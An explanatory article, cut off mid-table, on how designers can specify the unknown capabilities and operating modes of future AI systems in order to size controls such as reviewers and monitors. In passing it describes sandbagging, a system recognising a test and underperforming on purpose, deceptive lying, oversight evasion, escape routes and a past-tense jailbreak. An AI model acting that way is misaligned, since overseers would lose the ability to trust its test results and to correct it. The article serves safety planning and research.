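# Specifying the unknown capabilities of future AI systems in order to design controls for them

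## Why a control depends on knowing what the system can do

Companies and governments try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm with controls such as human review of a system's actions, limits on who may use it, monitoring software and legal duties on its developer. A control that works for one system may fail with another, so its designers need to know, at least roughly, what the system can do, how fast it works, which tools it has and how many copies of it run at once. Engineers can find this out for an existing system by testing it and watching it in use. For a system that nobody has built yet, they have to work from a description that lacks much of this information. Attempts to estimate what is missing, early enough to design useful controls, draw on safety engineering, AI model testing and forecasting.

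### The basic terms

Safety engineers call a protective measure a control. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Control* reproduces the definition from ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, in which a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk and may be a process, policy, device or practice. According to a note to that definition, controls do not always have the effect that their designers intended or assumed. For AI, a control in this sense is any technical, organisational or legal measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system. Much of the AI literature uses the word differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "control" for the ability to influence or halt a system's behaviour, and "safeguard" for the protective measure.

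A capability is something a system can do when given a task and particular tools and resources, whether or not it does so in normal use. A customer-service chatbot that could write working attack software has that capability even if no customer ever asks for it. Researchers distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are the ways a system tends to behave. A control has to account for capabilities that the system rarely displays, because an unusual request or a fault may lead the system to use them.

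The operating mode is how people run the system: the number of copies, their speed, memory, tools and connections, and who supervises them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use similar factors in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They separate a system's deployment context (what people use it for, and where) from its affordances (its means of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). An email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages without asking anyone is a permission. They start from these outside factors because, in their view, researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. The operator can also choose these factors, while the system's capabilities have to be discovered.

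A specification is a written statement of the capabilities and operating modes that a control is meant to handle. It might require a monitoring program to handle up to 50 copies of a system, each with internet access and able to work unattended for a day.

Much of the older literature on future AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the definition. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a system that excels in many fields could count as AGI under an economic definition yet lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. The same work cites wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with the definition they used and the lead time they thought they had. The label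 is little help in designing a control because it doesn't specify the system's speed, number of copies or tools. Dangerous capabilities may well also appear before any system qualifies as AGI.

### A reviewer and a faster system

For example, a company might let an AI system handle its purchasing and employ one person to check the system's actions as they happen. The share of actions this person can check depends on how fast the system acts. A reviewer who can check 200 actions an hour will see all of them if the system takes 150 an hour, but only 1.3% if it takes 15,000.

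How bad that is depends on what a harmful act looks like. Suppose the reviewer picks actions at random and recognises a harmful one on sight. The reviewer has a 1.3% chance of catching a harm that takes a single action. If the harm is spread over ten actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 13%, and it reaches 50% at 52 actions. Assuming that the reviewer recognises harmful actions is also an assumption about what the system can do, since a system that drafts contracts better than the reviewer reads them could include a bad clause that the reviewer checks and misses.

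The company could also reach 15,000 actions an hour without changing the underlying model, by running 100 copies at 150 actions an hour each. A specification that covered capabilities but not the operating mode would miss this. Designing for the worst case could be wasteful, because full coverage of the fast system takes 75 reviewers, and 74 of them would have nothing to do if the system turned out to be the slow one.

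### Controls take time, and the evidence comes late

The purchasing company can count its system's actions and hire reviewers accordingly. Someone designing controls for a future system cannot do this, because nobody can observe the system's capabilities until it exists. Designers cannot wait until then, since the controls must be ready when the system arrives and it takes time to train reviewers, write and test monitoring software, or pass a law.

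Suppose that a monitoring program takes 18 months to build and that the developer can first test the new AI model two months before release. To have the program ready by release, its designers must begin 16 months before there is anything to test. In general, if a control takes time $L$ to build and the system can first be tested a time $W$ before its first use, the designers work without direct evidence for $L - W$ whenever $L$ is larger than $W$. A developer can lengthen $W$ by holding back a finished system, though Bengio and colleagues note that it may lose market share by delaying. It can also shorten $L$, for instance by keeping trained reviewers in reserve, which costs money even if it never needs them.

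$L$ is especially long for legal controls. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation usually takes years, while AI capabilities improve noticeably from month to month. They call the resulting choice the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

Even $L - W$ probably understates the difficulty, because a first test does not reveal everything. Some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the model's training. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), people often discover unexpected capabilities and limitations only after a system is in use.

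Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the race between systems and controls as a difference:

$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

Here $C_{AI}$ stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time $t$, and $C_{control}$ for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. If $C_{AI}$ grows faster, the gap $G$ widens. The formula is presented as shorthand, since neither quantity has an agreed measure, and a widening gap does not prove that controls are inadequate if they had a margin to begin with. Its useful part is the definition of $C_{control}$, which includes understanding and evaluation, so ignorance about a system directly reduces the ability to control it.

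### How aircraft designers avoid the problem

Engineers of bridges and aircraft usually decide what load a structure must bear before they design it. A bridge designer starts from the heaviest traffic and the strongest wind that the bridge must withstand. For large airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 25.301 Loads* (2010) states strength requirements as "limit loads", the maximum loads expected in service, and "ultimate loads", which are the limit loads multiplied by a factor of safety. For small aeroplanes, the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, normally sets that factor at 1.5. Its helicopter rules also take account of how the aircraft is operated, requiring the manufacturer to show that it meets the flight load requirements at every weight from the design minimum to the design maximum, with any practical distribution of disposable load that the flight manual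 allows.

A margin of 1.5 makes sense only when the estimate of the load is already fairly good. If the purchasing company planned for 150 actions an hour and added the same margin, it could check 225, which is 1.5% of what the fast system does. Forecasts for AI systems can miss by far more than half, and AI developers have no equivalent of the physics that relates an aircraft's weight and speed to the stress on its wings. Bengio and colleagues note that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind about AI systems.

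Aircraft designers can also make a load known by limiting it. A pressurised cabin has a relief valve, and under the rules for small aeroplanes, designers base their calculations on the highest pressure the valve permits, multiplied by 1.33 when they consider pressure alone. The purchasing company could likewise cap its system at 200 actions an hour. It would then know the rate without knowing much about the system, but it would lose nearly 99% of the fast system's output and still not know how much damage a single action could do.

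### How research on AGI risk described its subject

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) examined how the literature on AGI risk had dealt with all this. Most of the researchers were specialists in human factors, the study of how people and technology work together. They followed PRISMA, a standard set of reporting rules for systematic reviews. On 26 August 2020 they searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database for articles that combined a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity" with one such as "risk", "safety" or "threat". They found 136 articles, or 97 after removing duplicates. They excluded 80 of these based on their titles and abstracts, and six more after reading them in full. They found another five in the bibliographies of the remaining 11, for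 a total of 16.

From each article they recorded, among other things, the specification or functionality of the AGI, the method of analysis, the risks and the proposed controls. They sorted the risks into six categories:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its human owners or managers, during development or afterwards
- unsafe goals, whether people set them or the system develops them
- the development of unsafe AGI, chiefly through a race to be first
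- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management, meaning risk management and legal processes that do not fit AGI
- existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole

The list mixes causes, institutional weaknesses and outcomes, and a designer cannot tell from any of its categories how large or how fast a control must be. For example, a system could remove itself from human control by leaving through a network connection or by persuading an employee to let it out. These routes require quite different preventive measures, and which measures matter depends on the system's connections and its skill at persuasion.

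The articles proposed controls such as confining the system, allowing it only to answer questions, setting up review boards for research, signing an international treaty and taxing AGI. The reviewers sorted controls into three classes, and only one study, by Barrett and Baum from 2017, covered all three. It presented a set of fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

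At most three of the 16 articles described what the AGI would do, and the other 13 discussed AGI in general. One of the three surveyed people on how they saw AGI in 12 professions, smart homes and autonomous vehicles. Another considered a "malicious" AGI, which describes its intent more than its functions. The third named the manufacturing, communication and technology sectors. None of the 16 dealt specifically with defence or healthcare, although a 2017 survey by Seth Baum had found military connections in nine of 45 active AGI projects. Eight of the articles were philosophical discussions, and five used some form of modelling.

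McLean and colleagues regard the missing descriptions as a significant limitation because most formal risk assessment methods need at least some account of the tasks a system performs and the goals it pursues. The most advanced methods also need an account of the wider system in which the work takes place. Without specifications, they write, "it is not possible to accurately forecast the range of risks". They add that the gap raises questions about the validity and completeness of the risks already listed. They also warn that early controls may stop working as an AGI redesigns and improves itself, a problem that no initial specification would remove.

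The figure of 16 covers only journal articles up to August 2020, not the whole field. The reviewers left out conference papers, preprints and books, though they acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new work at conferences. Their claim about specification rests on how risk assessment works. They did not compare controls designed with and without a specification, and some researchers hold that certain controls need none. The argument still seems sound for controls that must have a particular size or speed, such as the purchasing reviewer. It is weaker for noticing that a danger exists, which people can often do from a very general description.

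Five of the six reviewers returned to this difficulty with two other colleagues in *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues). They observe that it is hard to identify AGI's risks in advance, and to develop the controls it would require, because AGI does not yet exist. They worked from one imagined system, an uncrewed combat aircraft.

### Three kinds of ignorance

The blanks in a specification are not all alike, and a designer has to treat them differently.

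Some unknowns are quantities the designer can already name, such as the number of actions a future system will take in an hour. The designer can plan for these using a range. If the rate is between 150 and 15,000, the purchasing company needs between one and 75 reviewers. Any measurement or trend that narrows the range helps the company avoid paying reviewers it doesn't need, or avoid the harm that could result from having too few.

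Other blanks concern events that people have described but cannot assign a probability to. A system might split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless, or it might sandbag, which means performing worse in a safety test than it does elsewhere. Experimenters have observed sandbagging, but that does not give the probability that a particular future system will do it in a particular test. A designer can sometimes decide whether to build a control without estimating such a probability. Suppose a control costs $c$ and would fully prevent a harm of size $H$. On expected cost alone, it is worth building if the probability of the harm exceeds $c/H$. If the control costs one million dollars and the harm would cost one billion, the threshold is 0.1%. The designer then has to judge only whether the probability is above 0.1%, which may be much easier than estimating it.

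A designer cannot set a range or a threshold for a possibility that nobody has listed. The designer can search for such possibilities, or build controls that work whatever the cause, such as a reliable way to stop the system. AI companies have promised little of this searching. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which 12 AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. On commitments to identify previously unknown risks, nine companies scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. The scores rate written commitments, so a company may be doing more than it has promised.

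An item can move from one group to another as people learn more. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got harmful requests past a model's safety training by rephrasing them, for instance in the past tense. No specification could have included this method before someone thought of it, but testers can now try it on any new model and count how often it works.

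## Writing down the capabilities and operating modes that are unknown

A designer can start by listing these unknowns on a specification sheet, a table with one row for each property of the future system. Each row gives a range of values, the evidence for that range, and the control that would fail if the system were at the upper end. For the purchasing company, the row for speed would give a range of 150 to 15,000 actions an hour and list the single reviewer as the control that would fail.

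Giving a range keeps the designer from planning around a best guess and forgetting that it was a guess. Writing the evidence beside the range lets other people check it, or change it when better tests appear. Naming the control keeps the sheet short, because properties that no control depends on can be left out. "Upper end" here means the end that is hardest for the control to handle, which for some properties is the smallest number.

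### Capabilities

Breadth is the variety of tasks a system can do. A company that buys a system to handle purchasing will probably design its controls to guard against bad purchases. If the system can also program, an employee could ask it for a script that gets around the purchasing checks, and nobody would have planned for that.

Depth is the level of skill in one field. A system may surpass its reviewer's skill in contract law long before it does in accounting, so the specification needs a separate line for each field that matters.

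Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. Some protections depend, often unintentionally, on a system being unreliable. Bengio and colleagues observe that when current models show behaviour that could undermine human control, they "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". A small improvement in the reliability of each step can remove most of this protection. Suppose a harmful plan takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the system cannot correct its mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 8% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 61%, and at 99.9% it is 95%.

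Researchers usually measure the length of an AI system's unaided work by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Bengio and colleagues report that this length has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate it grows about 11-fold in two years. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow 64-fold. A designer who doesn't know which rate will hold should use a range that covers both. This growth threatens inspection of the finished work as a control, because a reviewer with one free afternoon cannot check 64 hours of work.

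*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current systems learn only during training or within a single context. A system that kept learning after deployment could pick up skills after its developer had finished testing it, which would make the test results out of date.

The last two capabilities are modelling other people and modelling the system's own situation. A system that predicts people's beliefs and reactions well can weaken any control that relies on a person's approval. Bengio and colleagues describe a game-playing AI that explained its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. That lie was easy to see through, but a system with a better model of its listener could lie more convincingly. A system's ability to model its own situation, which researchers call situational awareness, includes recognising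 that it is being tested. This can make test results unreliable, which weakens the evidence for every other line of the specification.

### Operating modes

The range for an operating mode covers the choices that developers and customers might make. If a developer caps one of these choices in software, the designer should still record what would happen if someone removed the cap.

Speed and the number of copies together determine the total rate of actions. Copies also share their flaws. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of accepting a certain forged invoice, about one of them will accept it, whereas 100 copies of one model might all accept it. A second copy used to check the first could make the same mistake.

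Memory is what the operator lets the system keep between sessions. A monitor that judges each session separately can miss a plan spread over many sessions that each look harmless. Memory can also stand in for learning. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that many current models cannot retain new information across sessions and make up for it with very long inputs or external retrieval. A low figure for learning is therefore not very reassuring if the operator gives the system a good way to store and retrieve notes.

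Tools determine what a system can affect. A system with access to cloud computing, for instance, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Connections between agents multiply quickly, since $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for 100. A monitor that checks each agent's log separately could miss agents working together in a way no one had specified.

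Supervision covers who sees the system's actions and when that person can intervene. Some operators rely on the system to ask for help. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, places its agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at this level carries out well-defined sub-tasks. At level 3 it would also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. Supervision that waits for a request therefore fails with the less capable agent, which makes the low end of this range the harder one to supervise in this way.

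### What published schemes supply

Designers can base the sheet on existing classifications of AI capabilities. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out an influential early scheme from Google DeepMind. It grades performance in five levels, from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to better than everyone. It divides generality only into narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five levels, which are better suited to specifying a range.

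A general system's rating in the 2023 scheme is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks. A system rated "competent" may be superhuman at a few of them, and a control may fail on those few, so the designer needs to record the system's highest performance on the sheet. A control also has to handle users who can get more out of the system than most people do. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" in potential but perhaps only "competent" in practice, because most people found it hard to write good prompts.

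*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

The component scores are more useful to a designer than the totals. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics and nothing for storing long-term memories, where GPT-4 also scored zero. Reynolds objects that, under equal weights, a system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would still get nine points. Planning counts for only 1% of the total and theory of mind (inferring what other people believe) for 2%, though both matter greatly for human oversight. GPT-5 got full marks on both. The scale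 also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a full score puts no upper bound on a system's capabilities. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, this one excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether performance that depends on prompting counts.

Bengio and colleagues start from the harm and ask which capabilities could let a system undermine human control. Their 2026 table, which they call non-exhaustive, lists agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. It doesn't specify levels for these capabilities, and they note that experts disagree about which combination or level would be enough to undermine control. They discuss offensive capabilities, such as the ability to prevent people from regaining control, only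 in the surrounding text.

| Property | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues (table only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Narrow or general | Ten abilities | No entry |
| Depth in a field | Five levels | Up to a well-educated adult | No levels |
| Reliability | Part of performance | Avoiding false recall | No entry |
| Length of unaided work | No entry | Short planning tasks | Long-term goals, without a measure |
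| Learning after deployment | Learning new skills | Storing memories | No entry |
| Modelling of people | Theory of mind | Theory of mind | Theory of mind, persuasion, deception |
| Modelling of its own situation | Knowing when to ask for help | No entry | Situational awareness |
| Speed | No entry | Simple tasks | No entry |
| Number of copies | No entry | No entry | Copies the system makes itself |
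| Memory supplied by the operator | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Tools | No levels | No entry | Skill in using them |
| Connections to other agents | No entry | No entry | Skill in delegating |
| Supervision | Six levels of autonomy | No entry | Skill in evading it |

The lower half of the table is nearly empty. Morris and colleagues grade supervision, from a person working without AI to a fully autonomous agent, and they stress that higher capability allows more autonomous use but doesn't require it. Outside their table, Bengio and colleagues discuss access, permissions and how critical the surrounding systems are. Neither group covers the number of copies an operator runs.

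This is understandable, because the AGI schemes were meant to measure progress and a hundred copies are no more intelligent than one. Google DeepMind's newer framework comes somewhat closer to what a designer needs. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties and report a profile. They treat response speed and the system's propensities as separate from the faculties but recommend measuring both. They also recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since results for the bare model would not represent the system in use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further by setting numerical thresholds for some operating conditions. One of its levels requires a project lasting at least 30 days, a measured benefit from coordination and extension to at least one new family of tools. These thresholds are proposed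 defaults, so they are more useful as examples of units than as evidence for a range.

### How much the evidence narrows a range

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties, several of which belong on the sheet. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. Six properties, including persuasion and strategic deception, were rated "weakly plausible". Autonomous replication was rated "speculative", because the two available studies had opposite results, and situational awareness was rated "weakly implausible".

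These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities. On a specification sheet, a label of "weakly plausible" should produce a wide range rather than a low value. The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so even a perfect study of them would be little help in setting the upper end of the range for a system due in 2028. None of the 19 rated high on holding outside the laboratory. That may never change for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a system can escape would risk letting it escape.

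Careful readers disagree about whether AI models have situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably in tests. Uuk and colleagues give more weight to a methodologically stronger study that found against it, and doubt that the positive studies can distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. They add that more generous scoring could change their verdict to "weakly plausible". A designer has little choice but to record the full range of these assessments.

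### The dispute over the term AGI

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" is too contested to guide research. One trap they describe is the "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the term appear to share a goal when they don't. Vague goals also lead to bad experiments, since nobody can say what result would count against a claim about AGI. Another trap, "generality debt", is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

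A control designer can respond by not using the term "AGI". Two people who disagree about whether a system is an AGI can still agree on how many actions it takes in an hour and whether one reviewer can keep up. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals in place of one general one, and listing a system's properties separately is close to that advice.

The reply works better for operating modes than for capabilities. Anyone can count copies, but measuring "breadth" requires a list of tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish eight meanings of generality in machine learning alone. They also argue that supposedly technical definitions often hide social and ethical choices. Deciding which harms deserve a line is such a choice, so the disagreement becomes smaller and easier to see, but it remains. A law that refers to 13 ranges is also harder to write than one that refers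 to a single named level, and Morris and colleagues want shared definitions partly to give policymakers clear criteria.

### Five lines for one system

Suppose the purchasing company expects to replace its system in two years and wants to choose controls now. Part of its sheet might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Property | Range | Evidence | Control that fails at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
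| Actions per hour, all copies together | 150 to 15,000 | Log of the present system; cost of running 100 copies | One reviewer checking every action |
| Longest unaided task, in hours of a skilled person's time | 1 to 64 | Trial of the present system; no growth, or doubling every four months | Checking only the finished work |
| Skill in drafting contracts | 50th to 99th percentile of professional buyers | Blind grading of the present system's contracts, plus a guess at progress | A reviewer looking for bad clauses |
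| Recognising a test | Never to usually | Conflicting studies of older models | Testing before use |
| Suppliers' agents it negotiates with | 0 to 40 | Survey of suppliers | A monitor that reads only the company's own log |

The company cannot investigate every unknown, so it has to rank them. For each one, it can compare the control it would choose if the true value were at the bottom of the range with the control it would choose if the value were at the top. If the two are the same, learning the true value would not change the choice, so the unknown can rank low even if its range is wide.

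Decision theorists express this as the value of information. Let $x$ be the unknown property, $d$ the choice of control, and $L(d,x)$ the cost of the control plus the expected harm that remains. The most the company should pay to learn $x$ is

$$V = \min_d E[L(d,x)] - E[\min_d L(d,x)]$$

The left-hand term is the expected cost of the best single choice the company can make without knowing $x$, and the right-hand term is the expected cost if it could learn $x$ before choosing.

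For the contracts line, the company can keep its present reviewer for $100,000 a year or pay outside lawyers $400,000. If the system's drafting skill exceeds the reviewer's ability to check it, the reviewer will miss clauses that cost $1 million a year, which the lawyers would catch. If the chance of this is 50%, the expected annual cost is $600,000 with the reviewer and $400,000 with the lawyers, so the company should hire the lawyers. If it knew in advance whether the system had this skill, it would pay $100,000 half the time and $400,000 the other half, or $250,000 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to $150,000 a year. The 50% is a guess, but the choice depends only on whether the chance exceeds 30%.

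The line for speed has a hundredfold range, but this may not matter. If the system will work overnight, when no reviewer is on duty, the company needs monitoring software anyway, and software that handles 20,000 actions an hour is the right choice anywhere in the range. The length of unaided tasks matters little if the company can cheaply make the system stop for inspection after every few hours' worth of work. The company can decide for itself how many suppliers' agents to allow.

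The ability to recognise a test should probably come first, although it looks the least like a purchasing problem. A system that recognised the contract test and drafted badly on purpose would lead the company to keep its reviewer. The company would then pay $1.1 million a year instead of $400,000, and it would be more confident in that choice than if it had never run the test.

Ranking one line at a time misses combinations. A system that drafts superb contracts is less worrying if it cannot send them, and Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well. Even if each of the 13 properties could only be high or low, there would be 8,192 combinations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more broadly that trying to anticipate how a superintelligent system might escape control is futile. That may be true of such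 a system, but the purchasing company has a more ordinary problem and can work through in detail a few combinations that a buyer might plausibly run.

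## Building a detailed description of a system that does not exist

To work through one of those combinations, the purchasing company has to describe the people, equipment and rules that would surround the system, as well as setting a value for each line of its sheet. For example, whether a system that drafts excellent contracts can do damage depends on who signs them, who pays the suppliers and who would notice a bad clause. The result is called an envisioned system, a detailed description that lets people analyse the risks of a system that does not exist yet.

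### The envisioned world problem

Designers of aviation and spaceflight systems faced this difficulty long before anyone tried to describe an AGI. Human-factors researchers call it the envisioned world problem: how to design technology for a workplace that does not exist yet. Studying the present workplace helps only so much, because new technology changes the work, the skills it takes and the ways it can go wrong. Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, list four difficulties that Woods and Dekker had described in 2000:

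- Plurality: there are several versions of how the change will affect the work.
- Ungrounded: an idea about the future can lose touch with the research on what such changes do to people and their work, or even contradict it.
- Underspecification: each idea is vague about much of what working in that future would involve.
- Overconfidence: advocates expect the system to have the consequences they predict and no others.

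A specification sheet with blanks is underspecified, but filling them in with a detailed story can make overconfidence worse, because a system with a name and a list of duties feels more certain than a range of possibilities.

Dekker and Woods's 1999 article *To Intervene or not to Intervene* showed how to get evidence about a workplace that did not yet exist. Aviation planners were proposing "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would stop directing every flight and step in only in exceptional situations. Dekker and Woods chose not to wait for a fuller design because findings have less influence on a system the later they arrive.

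They built their studies around future incidents, which are failures or near misses that could happen in the proposed system. They chose events that could occur in any generation of air traffic control, such as a thunderstorm or a loss of cabin pressure. For the study they describe most fully, they gathered four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot in front of a mock radar display and gave them faked pages from future handbooks. In the scenario, an aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, as rush-hour traffic approached.

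One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would be chaotic. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controller with messages. Taking command of only the nearest few aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace. A general warning was little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers never agreed and ended up with an option that left them no control over the situation.

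Before anyone had built the system to be supervised, Dekker and Woods concluded that a supervisor who waits for exceptions is in a double bind. Stepping in early is hard to justify, and stepping in late leaves too little time. They thought neither training nor an automatic alarm would remove the dilemma. An alarm only moves the decision to the designers, who typically set its threshold too early or too late.

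The study was small, used static displays and set no hard time limit. Dekker and Woods argue that research of this kind depends less on a realistic simulator than on realistic problems and expert participants. They could also work from the proposed rules and technologies that the planners of free flight had already published, an advantage that nobody describing an AGI has.

### Starting from the work

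Miller and Feigh recommend describing the future work first and choosing the technology afterwards. They use the example of spacewalks on missions far from Earth. Up to July 2016, 28% of spacewalks had significant incidents that required immediate help from specialists on the ground. A radio signal takes between 4 and 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an astronaut on Mars could wait 40 minutes for an answer from Earth.

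The researchers spent about two years studying how NASA runs spacewalks now, interviewing flight controllers and managers and reviewing archived recordings. They identified managing the timeline and managing life support as two functions that matter throughout a spacewalk. Their method then examines where today's tools would fall short in supporting such functions in the future setting. On a distant mission, the crew member inside the spacecraft would probably have to take over some of the ground controllers' work, so the researchers designed decision software for that person.

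Developers often build a tool for today's problems, install it and leave its users to invent workarounds. Miller and Feigh cite an automated air traffic control project that took 14 years and $5 billion and never went into service. They blame a narrow focus on technology and a poor definition of the future work.

Starting a system's description from the work to be done assumes that most present constraints will still apply. That is safe for spacewalks, since astronauts on Mars will also need oxygen, but riskier for an AGI, which might change what work there is to do.

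### From Prometheus to MILTON

Researchers can also borrow an imagined system from fiction. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) used Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark, to ask how human factors could help manage the risks of such a system. They identified 15 categories of human-factors method and concluded that all of them could contribute to the design, though some methods would need extending. A borrowed system is convenient for surveying methods, but a risk analysis needs more detail about the system's duties and contacts than most stories supply.

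*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AGI that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050. It is called MILTON, for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. A 2021 review of AGI risk research by several of the same researchers had found few descriptions of what an AGI would do, so the team designed MILTON with specific functions in a specific setting.

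They developed it in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which of the functions now carried out on the roads an AGI could perform. In the other two, they built an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram used in the Work Domain Analysis method.

An abstraction hierarchy describes a workplace in levels, from its purposes at the top to its physical equipment at the bottom. Each level gives the reason for the level below it and the means of achieving the level above it. For the purchasing company, the top level might be "obtain supplies at a fair price". Below that would be the principles that constrain the work, such as staying within the budget, and then functions such as comparing offers. The software and telephones would come lower down. According to Miller and Feigh, the top three levels stay the same whatever technology the workplace uses. That makes the diagram suitable for a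 system whose technology nobody knows yet.

McLean and colleagues began by giving MILTON four goals, all long-standing concerns of road policy: safety, efficiency, the environment and the economy. They then asked which people, machines and infrastructure such a system would include, what privacy, human rights and fairness would require of it, and whether the public would trust it. To describe the current road system, they used their own experience and an existing model of who controls what in Australian road transport. That model follows an accident model called STAMP.

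In the finished description, the government owns MILTON. The system controls autonomous vehicles, intelligent road infrastructure, electronic signs and surveillance systems, and it communicates with road users through apps, radio, news and social media. People still drive some of the cars, because the researchers assumed that conventional vehicles would still exist in 2050. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

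### Tasks, actors and information

Six of the eight researchers then met in person for two days to turn the description into a model they could analyse. They used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a method that represents a joint activity as three networks. The other two researchers reviewed the networks, and the group revised them until everyone agreed.

| Network | What it contains | What a link means | Size | Links | Reported density |
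|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Things that somebody or something has to do | One task follows, accompanies, influences or depends on another | 5 tasks, with 37 sub-tasks | 15 | 0.75 |
| Social | People, organisations and machines | Two actors communicate or exchange data | 33 actors | 546 | 0.51 |
| Information | Facts that the actors use | Two pieces of information are related | 41 pieces | 433 | 0.27 |

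The five tasks are operating the roads, monitoring the roads, operating the AGI, managing the AGI and managing public relations. The actors include MILTON, cyclists, insurers, the police and phone apps. The information ranges from traffic conditions to MILTON's own plans.

Density is the share of possible links that a network actually has. In a network of $n$ points, each point can have a link to $n-1$ others, so with $E$ links the density is

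$$D = \frac{E}{n(n-1)}$$

Five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 links, and 15 of 20 is 0.75. Each direction counts separately because information may pass from monitoring to operations without any passing back.

McLean and colleagues take the high figure to mean that the tasks are tightly coupled, so that poor performance in one could disrupt the whole road system. The figure is probably high partly because their network groups the 37 sub-tasks into five broad tasks to keep the analysis manageable, and two broad tasks are more likely to affect each other than two narrow ones.

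The figures for the social network don't match its description. McLean and colleagues write that they included only the links between MILTON and other actors. With 32 other actors and two directions, this allows at most 64 links and a density of about 0.06, but they report 546 links. Their scores for individual actors imply that MILTON has only about 31 links, so the rest presumably run between other actors, such as drivers and their phone apps. This affects their conclusion that MILTON's social network is unusually well connected, with about twice the density of the networks in an earlier study of darknet markets. A network containing only MILTON's own links could not be that dense.

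Even so, this level of detail showed that managing public relations was linked to all the other tasks, which general discussions of AGI had missed. If the public distrusted MILTON, they might have it removed even if it managed the traffic well.

### What the researchers had to assume

McLean and colleagues had to choose an owner and duties for their system because it does not exist. The table lists five of their choices alongside invented alternatives.

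| Assumption | Their choice | An alternative | What would change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Around 2050 | 2030 | MILTON would have fewer autonomous vehicles to command and would depend more on signs, apps and drivers |
| Owner | The government | A private contractor | Shareholders would join the actors, and some traffic data would become a trade secret |
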